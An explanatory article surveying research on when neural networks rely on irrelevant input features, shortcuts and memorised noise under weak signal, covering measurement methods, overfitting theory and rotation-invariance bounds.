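# Do neural networks rely on irrelevant input features when the signal is weak?

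## What counts as an irrelevant feature and as relying on it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training tunes the weights on examples until the outputs match the known answers, but it doesn't mark which parts of an example matter. A chest X-ray shows the lungs, but also the patient's posture, the borders of the film and sometimes a small metal token that hospital staff placed in the frame. The network receives all of this as one grid of numbers.

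Pneumonia screening is the usual example of a network relying on an irrelevant feature. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on chest X-rays from three institutions. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from its metal token, and based much of its prediction on the local rate of pneumonia. It did reasonably well at familiar hospitals and surprisingly badly at new ones. The token is easier to see than signs of disease in a lung, which can be faint. When the useful part of the input is weak, a trained network may ignore the rest, memorise it, or rely on a feature that merely correlated with the answer in the training examples.

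The *label* is the answer the network should give, such as "pneumonia". A *feature* is a single input value (a pixel, a column in a table) or a pattern across several. Researchers tune the network's weights on *training data* and check the result on *test data*. They usually get both by splitting one collection at random. *Overfitting* means matching the training data in ways that fail on the test data. A *core feature* is one whose link to the label holds wherever people will use the model.

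### Four things that pass for noise

An *uninformative input* carries no information about the label, either alone or together with the other inputs. The last digit of a patient's record number is usually an example. A network that gives weight to such an input adds random error to its predictions, and this error shows up on ordinary test data.

*Memorised noise* is a matter of what the network has done, where an uninformative input is a property of the data. Suppose one training X-ray has a speck in the corner and the label "pneumonia". A large network can learn that this speck means pneumonia, which fixes the fit for one patient and helps with nobody else. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out how far this can go. When the noise has more dimensions than there are training examples, a classifier that looks only at the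 noise can fit every training label and still guess at random on new data. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) gives a neat way to measure the effect: blank out the core feature of a training example and see whether the output still goes with that example's label. The leftover noise holds no information about the label, so any agreement comes from memory. (The "spurious" features of that title are uninformative ones. Most other authors use the word for shortcuts.)

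A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so "grass" predicts "cow" fairly well but fails for a cow on a beach. A shortcut helps on data like the training data and does harm only when conditions change. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, formally define a shortcut as a feature that adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. Definitions vary, however. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count three in use: failure on changed data, a non-causal link to the label, and fragility under adversarial changes to the input. The first is the easiest to check because it requires only a second source of data.

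*Suppressor variables* seem irrelevant because they don't predict the outcome by themselves, but they improve predictions when combined with other features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Age alone doesn't predict the disease, but baseline blood pressure shifts with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. Dropping age therefore makes the predictions worse. Using age causes problems only if the relation between age and blood pressure changes, for example in a population where most older patients take blood pressure medication.

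These categories can work together. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) built a toy problem with a core feature (the animal, cow or camel), a shortcut (the background, grass or sand) and Gaussian noise specific to each example. The background agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and half of test examples, and they magnified it fivefold so that a model would learn it faster. Without the noise, the model relied on the background at first, then switched to the animal because of the training examples where the background and label disagreed. When the noise was present, the model memorised those exceptions, which left it no errors to correct, so it never learned the animal properly. Li and colleagues saw something similar with coloured digits, where adding Gaussian noise unrelated to the label increased the network's bias towards colour.

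### Three meanings of a low signal-to-noise ratio

"Low signal-to-noise ratio" (low SNR) can mean that *few of the inputs are useful*, as it does in *ChaosMining* (Shi, Kan and colleagues, 2024). Its default table has 100 noise columns beside the few that determine the target. Each of its images contains a 32-by-32-pixel picture in a 224-by-224 background, so one pixel in 49 matters.

Theorists often mean a *length ratio*. In the model of Cao and colleagues, each input consists of two patches. One holds a fixed signal vector μ multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, and the other holds a Gaussian noise vector with d dimensions and standard deviation σ in each. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d, so

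SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d).

The signal may be tiny by this measure, but it is present in every example and always correct, so the best possible classifier would make no mistakes.

Statisticians usually have the *label* in mind. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, write the label as y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the part that the inputs determine and ε is the part that they do not. Then

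SNR = Var(f(x)) / Var(ε), and the best attainable R² = SNR / (1 + SNR).

R² is the share of the variation in the label that a model explains. An SNR of 1 caps it at 0.5, and an SNR of 0.25 caps it at 0.2. Hastie and colleagues think 0.2 is fairly typical of noisy observational data, and that explaining even 2% of the variation in financial returns would be "huge". Ignoring irrelevant inputs doesn't raise the cap, because the noise is in the label.

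Three invented cases show how much the three measures can differ. In the first, a table has 101 columns of independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is the first column plus an error with variance 0.01. The second case is the same, except that the first column is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, which makes its numbers a hundred times larger but leaves the label unchanged. In the third, the table has a single column of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is that column plus an error with variance 49.

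| Dataset | Useful inputs | Signal length ÷ noise length | Best attainable R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 columns, small label error | 1 in 101 | about 0.1 | 0.99 |
| The same, first column in centimetres | 1 in 101 | about 10 | 0.99 |
| One column, large label error | 1 in 1 | no noise inputs | 0.02 |

The metre table is low on the first two measures and almost perfect on the last. The single-column table is the reverse, with a nearly unpredictable label and no irrelevant input for a network to rely on. The change of units matters because scale affects how quickly a network learns a feature, which is why Bayat and colleagues could make their shortcut faster to learn by magnifying it.

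Real datasets can be poor in several ways at once, and the problems add up. *Autotune* (2025), a paper on linear models, reports simulations with 750 inputs in which no method produced meaningful estimates once the label SNR fell below 0.66, even though an SNR of 0.66 still allows an R² of 0.4. A finding about "low SNR" therefore applies to another setting only if the same quantity is low there.

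### Random and structured noise

Random noise consists of values drawn independently for each input, like television static, while structured noise has its own patterns. Shi and colleagues use both. They put Gaussian pixels or a photograph of flowers behind the small picture, and Gaussian sound or rainforest recordings beside a spoken command.

An irrelevant feature can be a shortcut only if it helps predict the label, whether the feature is structured or random. Shi and colleagues chose their flower photographs without regard to the label, so the flowers don't help predict it. The grass behind a cow is just as structured, but it is a good predictor of the label. Their finding that networks generally cope better with structured than with random backgrounds therefore applies to backgrounds unrelated to the label, not to cases like grass and cows. Random noise is less easily tied to a label,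 but it can be. If one hospital's scanner produces grainier images and that hospital also treats more pneumonia, then graininess is a shortcut, even though no individual grain is informative.

### How to test for reliance

A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its output changes when only that feature changes. A correlation in the training data is not enough to establish reliance. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for training models to recognise contradiction, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but a model trained on MNLI may not use the word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model remove such cues through minimal edits that preserved the meaning, and measured how much the predicted probability changed. Of ten suspicious cues, the edits confirmed reliance on nine for the language model BERT and six for its relative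 RoBERTa.

For tabular data, the common way to measure reliance on a feature is to shuffle its column. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define *model reliance* as the model's average error with the column shuffled, divided by its normal error. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. When columns are correlated, shuffling one produces impossible cases, such as a toddler's height paired with an adult's weight, and the model's behaviour on those is weak evidence of its behaviour on real ones. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) discusses two ways to avoid this: drawing new values that fit the other columns, or retraining the model without the column.

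When testing whether a network relies on a feature, it is hard to decide how strongly to alter that feature. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, smoothed the texture out of photographs, and a standard image network kept 80% of its accuracy. When they shuffled small patches to destroy local shape, it kept 28%. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that a bigger drop in accuracy may just mean a more destructive alteration. They replaced the shuffling with a smooth distortion, compared alterations that left the categories about equally separable, and got the opposite ranking for all five convolutional networks they tried. Their comparison seems fairer, though its result also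 depends on the choice of distortion.

Another way to detect reliance is to test the model on data where the irrelevant feature no longer correlates with the label. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted shape.

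Outside toy problems, other things change along with the correlation. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier to spot fake news and tested it on topics it had not seen. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Most of the fall came from the new topics having a different proportion of fake articles. When the proportions were matched, the score was 0.94. Attributing the whole drop to a shortcut would therefore greatly overstate the classifier's reliance on it.

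The third test is to compare the model with one trained without the suspect feature. Tanaka and colleagues combined all three tests. Their model predicts which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem, using summary numbers computed from the problem's values. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale unevenly changes many of the summary numbers but not the right answer. The model's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23 under stretching. A second model, trained only on the summary numbers that stretching doesn't change, scored 0.45 both before and after. The irrelevant information therefore improved predictions on the unstretched problems but made them worse than the second model's on the stretched ones.

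Retraining a model on altered inputs gives weaker evidence of reliance on its own. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays with the lungs blacked out, and the networks still detected disease well above chance. This shows that there is usable information outside the lungs, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Fisher and colleagues stress that equally accurate models can rely on quite different inputs. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on whole images on altered ones. These networks did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, which is much more direct evidence that they relied on information outside the lungs.

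### Why good test accuracy does not settle the matter

A score of 99% on held-out data is decent evidence that a network has not memorised noise or put heavy weight on uninformative inputs, since both would lower its accuracy there. But it is no evidence against a shortcut, because a random split puts the shortcut into both the training and the held-out data, as *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) notes. For example, a network can tell the stars and moons apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, and no test on similar images can reveal which rule it has learned.

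Verma's fake-news collection shows how bad this can get. All the genuine articles came from a single newswire, and their topic labels never overlapped with those of the fake ones, so a classifier that saw only the topic label and not a word of the article scored a perfect 1.000. Even the protection against memorisation had a hole in it: with a careless split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. After Verma removed these giveaways the score barely moved, from 0.99 to 0.98, because the house style of the newswire remained. On a separately built collection of political claims, the same models had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

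Poor accuracy is ambiguous too. If the best attainable R² is 0.02, the R² of a perfect model and a useless one differ by only 0.02, so telling them apart takes a lot of test data.

### What theory, experiments and field studies can show

Researchers can prove exactly when a behaviour occurs if the data and network are simple enough to analyse. Cao and colleagues derive conditions under which a two-layer network learns the signal and others under which it overfits harmfully. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in another two-layer network, a shortcut comes to dominate when it is correlated with the label as strongly as possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether deep networks behave the same way on messy data.

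In laboratory experiments, the experimenter adds the irrelevant feature and so knows for certain that it is irrelevant. She can also change only its strength and measure the effect, which makes this the best setting for causal claims. But the setting is unrealistic, since a flower photograph pasted behind a tiny picture is not much like the data used in a bank or a hospital.

Field studies are more realistic, but they give less certainty about which features are irrelevant. Nobody can list every core feature of a chest X-ray. Sourget and colleagues note, for example, that fluid around the lungs may remain visible after the lungs are masked. A field study can show that a model fails at another hospital, and sometimes that a particular marker changes its predictions. It can seldom explain the whole failure, but only field studies provide evidence of how often the problem occurs in models that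 people use.

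## Theory: when noise unrelated to the label gets into the network

In any finite sample, an input unrelated to the label will still correlate with it slightly by chance. A model that fits the sample gives that input some weight, which makes its predictions on new data worse. A large network can also memorise the noise in individual training examples. For simple kinds of data, researchers have proved how much each of these effects harms predictions, and how the harm depends on the strength of the signal. Shortcut features need a separate theory because they really do predict the label in training.

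### What useless columns cost a linear model

*Least squares* chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. Suppose a table has 5,000 rows, one useful column and 100 uninformative ones, all of them independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The label is a multiple of the useful column plus random noise, and its total variance is also 1. With n rows and p columns, fitting the weights adds this much error on new data, on average:

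added error = noise variance × p / (n − p − 1).

Each fitted weight differs from its true value by a random error whose variance is about the noise variance divided by n. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly that figure for inputs with no correlation between columns. These errors add up across the p weights. The formula divides by n − p − 1 rather than n to allow for chance correlations among the columns.

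With 101 columns, p / (n − p − 1) is 101/4,898, or about 0.021. If the signal explains 1% of the label's variance, the added error is about 0.020, twice the signal's variance. R² on new data is then 0.010 − 0.020, or about −1%, which is worse than guessing a constant. If the signal explains 50%, the added error is about 0.010 and R² is still about 49%.

The two cases differ even more in how much the model relies on the useless columns. These columns produce two thirds of the variation in its predictions when the signal is weak, against 2% when it is strong. With the weak signal, the model would need about 10,100 rows just to predict as well as a constant guess.

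Shrinkage helps, but how much depends on the type. *Ridge regression* penalizes the squared weights (in neural networks, this is called weight decay). When the columns are uncorrelated and have the same scale, it shrinks every weight by the same proportion. With the 1% signal, the best penalty strength keeps a third of each weight, whether or not that weight is useful.

The *lasso* penalises the absolute size of the weights instead. It shrinks each weight toward zero by a fixed amount, and any weight smaller than that amount becomes zero. In the example, the useful weight is 0.1, a typical useless weight is about 0.014, and the largest of the hundred useless weights is usually about 0.04. Shrinking every weight by 0.04 therefore removes nearly all the useless columns and leaves the useful weight at 0.06.

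| Method | R² with a 1% signal | R² with a 50% signal |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, useful column only | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| Least squares, all 101 columns | −1.0% | 49.0% |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.3% | 49.0% |
| Lasso that just removes the useless columns | 0.8% | 49.9% |

### Why many networks cannot single out a column

Many neural networks behave like ridge in this respect because of a property called rotation invariance. Rotating a dataset means replacing its columns with mixtures of them. For example, a 45-degree rotation of two columns replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. This loses no information, since the rotation can be reversed. A learning method is *rotation invariant* if its predictions stay the same when the training and test inputs are rotated in the same way. Ridge has this property. The lasso doesn't, because a rotation can turn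 a label that depends on one column into a label that depends on many, and the lasso handles those two cases differently.

As Warmuth and colleagues explain, a network has the property if its first layer is fully connected (every neuron there receives every input), its starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, and plain gradient descent trains it. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error. The argument goes like this:

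1. A first-layer neuron with weights w responds to an input x only through the dot product w·x. Rotating both w and x leaves this number unchanged.
2. Independent Gaussian starting weights are as likely to point one way as another, so a rotated start is just as probable as the original.
3. The gradient for each neuron is the input x times a number that depends only on dot products. If the data rotate, every training step rotates with them.

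The later layers receive only the dot products, so the result holds whatever their form or number. It also holds if training stops early, because the weights rotate with the data at every step.

A network like this can't do better when one column determines the signal than when an even mixture of all the columns does. Warmuth and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the error. A rotation-invariant method has the same error on every rotated version of a problem, so its error on one version equals its average error over all of them. That average can't be smaller than the error of the best possible method for a signal in a random direction. The best possible method is almost the same as ridge regression, whose error is easy to calculate.

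Suppose the label equals one input, with variance 1, plus noise with variance σ². There are d inputs and m training examples per input, so md examples in total. Beyond the unavoidable σ², the average error of any rotation-invariant method is at least

(d − 1)/d × σ²/(σ² + m).

With d = 100 inputs and σ² = 99, the signal is 1% of the label's variance. For m = 10 (1,000 examples), the bound is 0.99 × 99/109, or about 0.90. The signal's variance is 1, so the network loses at least about 90% of what it could have explained. With 9,900 examples, it loses at least about half. If the signal made up 50% of the label's variance (σ² = 1), the loss at 1,000 examples could be as low as 9%.

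The same formula explains the ridge result in the 5,000-row table. There m is about 50 and the bound is 0.66, which leaves a third of the 1% signal. In simulations with 1,024 inputs, Warmuth and colleagues found that ridge and gradient descent reached the bound but did not beat it.

The bound assumes that the input data look the same in every direction. Warmuth and colleagues prove it for inputs made by stacking m copies of a random rotation matrix, and they report essentially the same curves for Gaussian inputs. If the useful column had twice the scale of the others, the data would vary most in that direction, and a rotation-invariant method could use this to find it. This is another reason why recording a column in centimetres instead of metres can change what a network learns. Standardising all columns to the same variance, a common step before training, removes this difference in scale.

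### Ways around the bound

A method can avoid the bound if it treats each column separately. *Multiplicative updates* do this by changing each weight in proportion to its current size. All weights start tiny. The weight on the useful column is pushed consistently in one direction, so it grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. The weights on useless columns get only weak pushes and stay near zero. A *spindly* network does much the same thing with ordinary gradient descent. It replaces each weight w with a product u × v and trains u and v. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so small weights change slowly.

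Multiplicative updates and spindly networks both rely on early stopping. They pass very close to the correct weights during training, but if they run for long enough, they end at the least-squares solution, which also fits the noise. The same is true of the endpoint for every method that Warmuth and colleagues compare, but gradient descent learns signal and noise at the same rate. For large m, the guaranteed error of multiplicative updates is smaller than the bound by a factor of roughly d/log d.

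The guarantee is of little use when the signal is very weak. In the example with 100 inputs and a 1% signal, the theorem for multiplicative updates starts to apply at about 6,600 examples per input (for 95% confidence). By then the lower bound for rotation-invariant methods has fallen to about 0.015. Multiplicative updates did far better than their guarantee in the simulations, but sampling error limits every algorithm. With 1,000 examples, the fitted weight on the useful column is about 3.2 standard errors from zero, and the largest weight on the 99 useless columns is typically about 2.7. Both vary from sample to sample, so picking the column with the largest weight would select a useless one roughly a third of the time.

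Adagrad and Adam, two widely used variants of gradient descent, set a separate step size for each weight, so the usual versions are not rotation invariant and the bound doesn't strictly cover them. But Warmuth and colleagues report that both learn the noise *before* the signal. They work out the path the weights take under Adagrad in a linear model. Adagrad divides each weight's steps by the size of its past gradients, and the weight on the useful column has the largest gradients, so it slows down the most. They leave open whether the same happens in networks with hidden layers, which matters because Adam is a standard choice for training deep networks.

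Warmuth and colleagues tested a real network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and its first layer was either fully connected or spindly. Both versions reached 85% accuracy on the original pictures. The researchers then doubled the number of inputs by adding pixels of random noise. The spindly network stayed at 85%, while the fully connected one dropped to 71%, even after much longer training. The fully connected network gave almost the same weight to the noise pixels as to the picture. When the researchers also added the correct label to the input as ten extra values, the spindly network reached 100% and the fully connected one 98%. Enough uninformative inputs can therefore lower a fully connected network's accuracy even when the signal is strong.

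*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to yes-or-no labels, which most classifiers learn from. If a patient's true risk is 30%, the *soft label* is 0.3 and the *hard label* is the actual outcome, yes or no. In the paper's model, the risk depends on s of the d inputs through a logistic curve. Given soft labels and more examples than inputs (n > d), a rotation-invariant method can recover the correct weights exactly. Given hard labels, its excess error is at least a constant times (d − 1)/n, however early training stops. The bound on the spindly version's excess error has a term of order s·log(d)/n, but also terms that don't shrink as n grows, so it doesn't establish that rate for arbitrarily large n.

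This matters in practice because the randomness in whether a patient falls ill is enough to make a fully connected network put weight on useless columns, even if nobody adds noise.

### When a network memorises the noise

A linear model with more training examples than features can't fit every label exactly, but a large network usually can. Cao and colleagues study what the network uses to fit them, using the two-patch data described earlier (the signal vector μ in one patch, Gaussian noise in the other). SNR here is the length ratio ‖μ‖/(σ√d).

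Their network has two layers. Each neuron applies the same weights w to both patches and passes each dot product z through the function max(0, z)^q, with q greater than 2. Half the neurons vote for the label +1 and half for −1. Every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the training patches to the weights, so at any time they have the form

w = starting weights ± γ·μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁·ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρₙ·ξₙ/‖ξₙ‖²,

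where ξᵢ is the noise patch of example i. The number γ measures how far the neuron has learned the signal, and ρᵢ measures how far it has memorised example i.

What the network learns first depends on whether γ or the ρs grow faster during training. All n examples increase γ because they share the same signal, while only example i increases ρᵢ. But when the SNR is low, the noise vector is much longer than the signal, so each example contributes more to its own ρᵢ than to γ. The power q amplifies any lead, since a neuron that already responds strongly to a pattern also learns it faster. Learning the signal takes time proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q, and memorising the noise takes time proportional to n/(σ√d)^q. The network therefore learns the signal first if n·SNR^q is larger than about 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

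The training loss becomes arbitrarily small in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the network learned the signal or fit the noise. Above the threshold, the loss on new data is also small. This is *benign overfitting*, where the network fits the training data perfectly and still predicts well. Below the threshold, γ hardly moves from its starting value, the network uses the noise to fit the labels, and the loss on new data stays above a fixed level. Cao and colleagues call this harmful overfitting.

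The threshold determines how much more data a weaker signal requires. With q = 3, the network needs eight times as many examples if the SNR is halved. The exponent depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a dot product into a neuron's output. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the threshold for the most common choice, the ReLU, max(0, z). The network learns if n‖μ‖⁴ is large compared with σ⁴d, or equivalently if n·d·SNR⁴ is larger than a constant.

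| Activation | Quantity that must be large enough | Examples needed if the SNR halves | If it falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z)³ | n·SNR³ | 8 times | 64 times |
| max(0, z)² | n·SNR² | 4 times | 16 times |
| max(0, z), the ReLU | n·d·SNR⁴ | 16 times | 256 times |

The ReLU row applies when the signal gets weaker while d stays the same. If the SNR instead halves because the noise has four times as many dimensions, four times as many examples are enough.

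Kou and colleagues also flipped each label with a small probability p, so no classifier can have an error rate below p on labels flipped the same way. Above the threshold, the network's error is very close to p, even though it also fits the wrong labels in its training data, which it can only do by memorising noise. Below the threshold, the error is at least p + 0.1.

Memorising noise can be harmless because two independent, high-dimensional noise vectors are almost perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, the overlap between two of them is typically about 1% of the overlap of one with itself. A memorised noise vector therefore contributes little to the network's output on a new example. Overfitting becomes harmful when the small contributions of all the memorised vectors add up to more than the contribution of the signal.

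### Flipping labels on purpose, and noise that differs by class

Randomly flipping labels during training can help a network below the threshold, as can more data. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR*, use the same kind of data with the activation max(0, z)². They prove that when n·SNR² is too small, standard gradient descent fits the training data as closely as one likes but still gets at least 24% of new examples wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Their only change is to flip each label with a small probability, with fresh random flips at every training step. The training loss then never gets close to zero, but the error on new examples is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, which is tiny if d is much larger than n².

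Wrong labels help because they hold back memorisation much more than signal learning. Once the network has memorised an example, flipping its label produces a large error and a strong push in the opposite direction, so the memorised part fluctuates around a fixed level instead of growing. The signal is learned from all the examples at once, and only a few of them have the wrong label at any step, so it keeps growing and eventually dominates. This takes longer than fitting the training data with standard gradient descent.

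Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 200 training examples, 2,000 dimensions and a flip rate of 10%. Standard gradient descent brought the training loss almost to zero but did poorly on new data. With random flips, the training loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. They also trained VGG-16, a deep image network, on part of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Random flips improved accuracy at every noise level, and more so when there was more noise. This suggests that the effect also occurs in deeper networks, although the proof covers only two-layer ones.

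Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, argue that harmful overfitting rarely happens in large modern networks, and that memorisation has been useful in experiments on datasets with many unusual examples. The earlier models draw the noise from the same distribution for every class, whereas Xu and Chen's model gives each class its own. Noise memorised from one cat picture then tends to overlap more with the noise in other cat pictures than in dog pictures, which can help the network classify an unusual cat.

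They prove that the network can now succeed in two ways. The signal can be strong enough, as before, or the noise can overlap much more within a class than between classes, which helps only with unusual examples. If neither condition holds, the error again stays above a fixed level. The theorem also suggests that small classes are at a disadvantage. Adding training examples of other classes raises the bound on the error for a class's unusual members, because the network memorises more of the other classes' noise.

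This is less of a reversal than it seems, because noise that is distributed differently in each class carries information about the label and is therefore a second, fainter signal. When Xu and Chen give all classes the same noise distribution, their theorem for strong signals reduces to the result of Kou and colleagues. Whether the useful noise is a core feature or a shortcut depends on whether the differences between classes persist where people use the model.

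### Averaging out heavy noise

Some networks learn from data that look like pure noise. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) used three standard sets of 28-by-28-pixel images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (Japanese characters). They gave each pixel in every training image a probability p of being replaced by a random value, and kept the correct label. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on about 54,000 of these images and tested them on clean ones.

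At p = 0.75, a person can hardly recognise the training images, but the networks still classified 80–90% of clean digits correctly, and 70–80% of the clothes and characters. At p = 0.8, accuracy was around 70% or higher on all three sets. It fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing, only when p was close to 1.

To explain this, Tahmassebpur and colleagues analyse an infinitely wide network when p is close to 1. They find that it simply compares the test image with the average training image of each class and picks the class with the best match. This holds for any number of layers and for a wide range of activation functions and noise distributions. Finite networks matched the calculation closely down to p of about 0.9. With less noise, they began to learn more complicated rules.

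Averaging works because the signal is the same in every image of a class while the noise is not. If one adds up k images, the surviving signal grows in proportion to k but the noise only in proportion to √k. For N training images with d pixels in C classes, this gives

SNR ~ (1 − p)²·d·N/C.

In this formula, SNR is the square of the network's average output score for the correct class, divided by the variance of that score across different noisy training sets. Under the formula, halving the surviving share of the image, for example from 4% to 2%, requires four times as many images to reach the same SNR. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the law at p = 0.97 by varying the number of images and the number of pixels. On logarithmic axes, SNR rose with N·d at a slope of 1.03, where the formula predicts 1.

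The accuracy also depends on how different the class averages are. Digits are centred and roughly the same size, so the average "7" still looks like a 7. A small sign of disease that can appear anywhere in the lung would mostly disappear from an average X-ray, so a network that only compared averages would miss it even with very little noise.

### Why the results are compatible

A network can fail on data with a perfect signal in every example, yet succeed on images that are 80% noise, partly because the two cases are tested differently. In the two-patch models, new examples are as noisy as the training examples, whereas Tahmassebpur and colleagues mostly tested on clean images.

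Suppose a classifier averages n training inputs, each the signal μ plus Gaussian noise, so that its average is μ plus some leftover noise. On a clean test input, the signal contributes ‖μ‖² to the score and the leftover noise contributes about σ‖μ‖/√n. The square of their ratio is n·d·SNR², where SNR is the ratio of the signal's length to the noise's. This is the law of Tahmassebpur and colleagues with SNR in place of 1 − p. On a noisy test input, the inner product of the leftover noise with the input's noise adds a term of about σ²√(d/n). The squared ratio of the signal's contribution to this term is n·d·SNR⁴, which is the ReLU threshold of Kou and colleagues. The higher power of SNR therefore comes from the noise in the test data.

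The amount of data differs just as much. With 5,400 images per class, 784 pixels and a length ratio of 0.1, these two quantities are about 42,000 and 420. Real digits overlap, so the true margins are smaller, but both numbers are far above 1. The harmful cases have few examples and very many noise dimensions. For q = 3, the theorems of Cao and colleagues require d to exceed the fourth power of the number of examples, ignoring other factors. With 100 examples, that means at least 100 million dimensions. The conditions are probably stricter than necessary, since Huang and colleagues saw the predicted behavior on artificial data with 200 examples and only 2,000 dimensions.

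The same network can also both memorise and average. Tahmassebpur and colleagues calculate that an infinitely wide network fits every noisy training image exactly, yet classifies clean images by their resemblance to the class averages, which is another example of benign overfitting.

The success with noisy images is consistent with the rotation-invariance bound. Comparing an image with class averages is a rotation-invariant method. It works well on digits because the signal is spread over many pixels, so a method that favoured single pixels would gain little. In the other Fashion-MNIST experiment, half of the inputs were useless in every training and test image, and the spindly network did much better.

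These results apply only to simplified settings. The rotation-invariance bound holds for networks of any depth and any stopping time, but it requires a fully connected first layer and inputs whose distribution is unchanged by rotation. It doesn't cover convolutional networks, whose filters each process a small area of the image, or decision trees, which split on one column at a time. Experiments on tabular data have tested whether this gives trees an advantage. The proofs for two-patch data cover only two-layer networks trained until the loss is small, whereas practitioners often stop as soon as the error on held-out data begins to rise. These proofs also assume that one patch contains the signal and another contains independent noise, which isn't true of real images.

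A more important restriction of the two-patch theorems is that the label has to be almost completely predictable from the signal. Cao and colleagues allow no label errors, and Kou and colleagues allow only a small fraction of flipped labels. For a label that is 99% noise, as stock returns roughly are, the relevant results are the least-squares formula and the bounds of Warmuth and colleagues and of Ghosh and colleagues. These results apply even when the best possible prediction is poor, though they concern much simpler data.

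## Theory: why a weak signal shifts weight to a shortcut

A shortcut predicts the label in the training data, so giving it some weight can be correct for those data. The right amount depends on how well the core feature predicts the label. When the core feature is noisy, even the best possible predictor relies on the shortcut, and the way networks learn can increase that reliance.

### What an ideal statistician would do

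Suppose we have unlimited training data and want to predict a label y, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from two features. The core feature is y plus noise of variance s, and the shortcut is y plus noise of variance 1. All the noise is Gaussian and independent. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 1/s, the variance of the label divided by the variance of the noise in the core feature.

She predicts a × core + b × shortcut. Her mean squared error is

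(1 − a − b)² + a²s + b².

This is smallest when a·s = b = 1 − a − b, which gives

a = 1/(1 + 2s), b = s/(1 + 2s).

The error is then also s/(1 + 2s). With s = 0.25 the weights are 0.67 and 0.17, and with s = 4 they are 0.11 and 0.44.

Now the shortcut loses its link to y but keeps its variance of 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the noise). The same weights give an error of

(1 − a)² + a²s + 2b².

For s = 0.25 that is 0.111 + 0.111 + 0.056 = 0.28. For s = 4 it is 0.790 + 0.049 + 0.395 = 1.23.

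| | Strong core feature (s = 0.25) | Weak core feature (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the core feature | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Weight on the shortcut | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Error while the shortcut works | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Error after it stops working | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Error using the core feature alone | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Error always guessing the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the weak core feature, the broken shortcut makes her predictions worse than no predictions. Tanaka and colleagues prove a general formula that splits such an error into the error that remains after averaging out the shortcut (0.840 here) and the variation that the shortcut causes (0.395). The first part is above 0.80 because she gave the core feature a weight of 0.11, when 0.20 would have been best without the shortcut.

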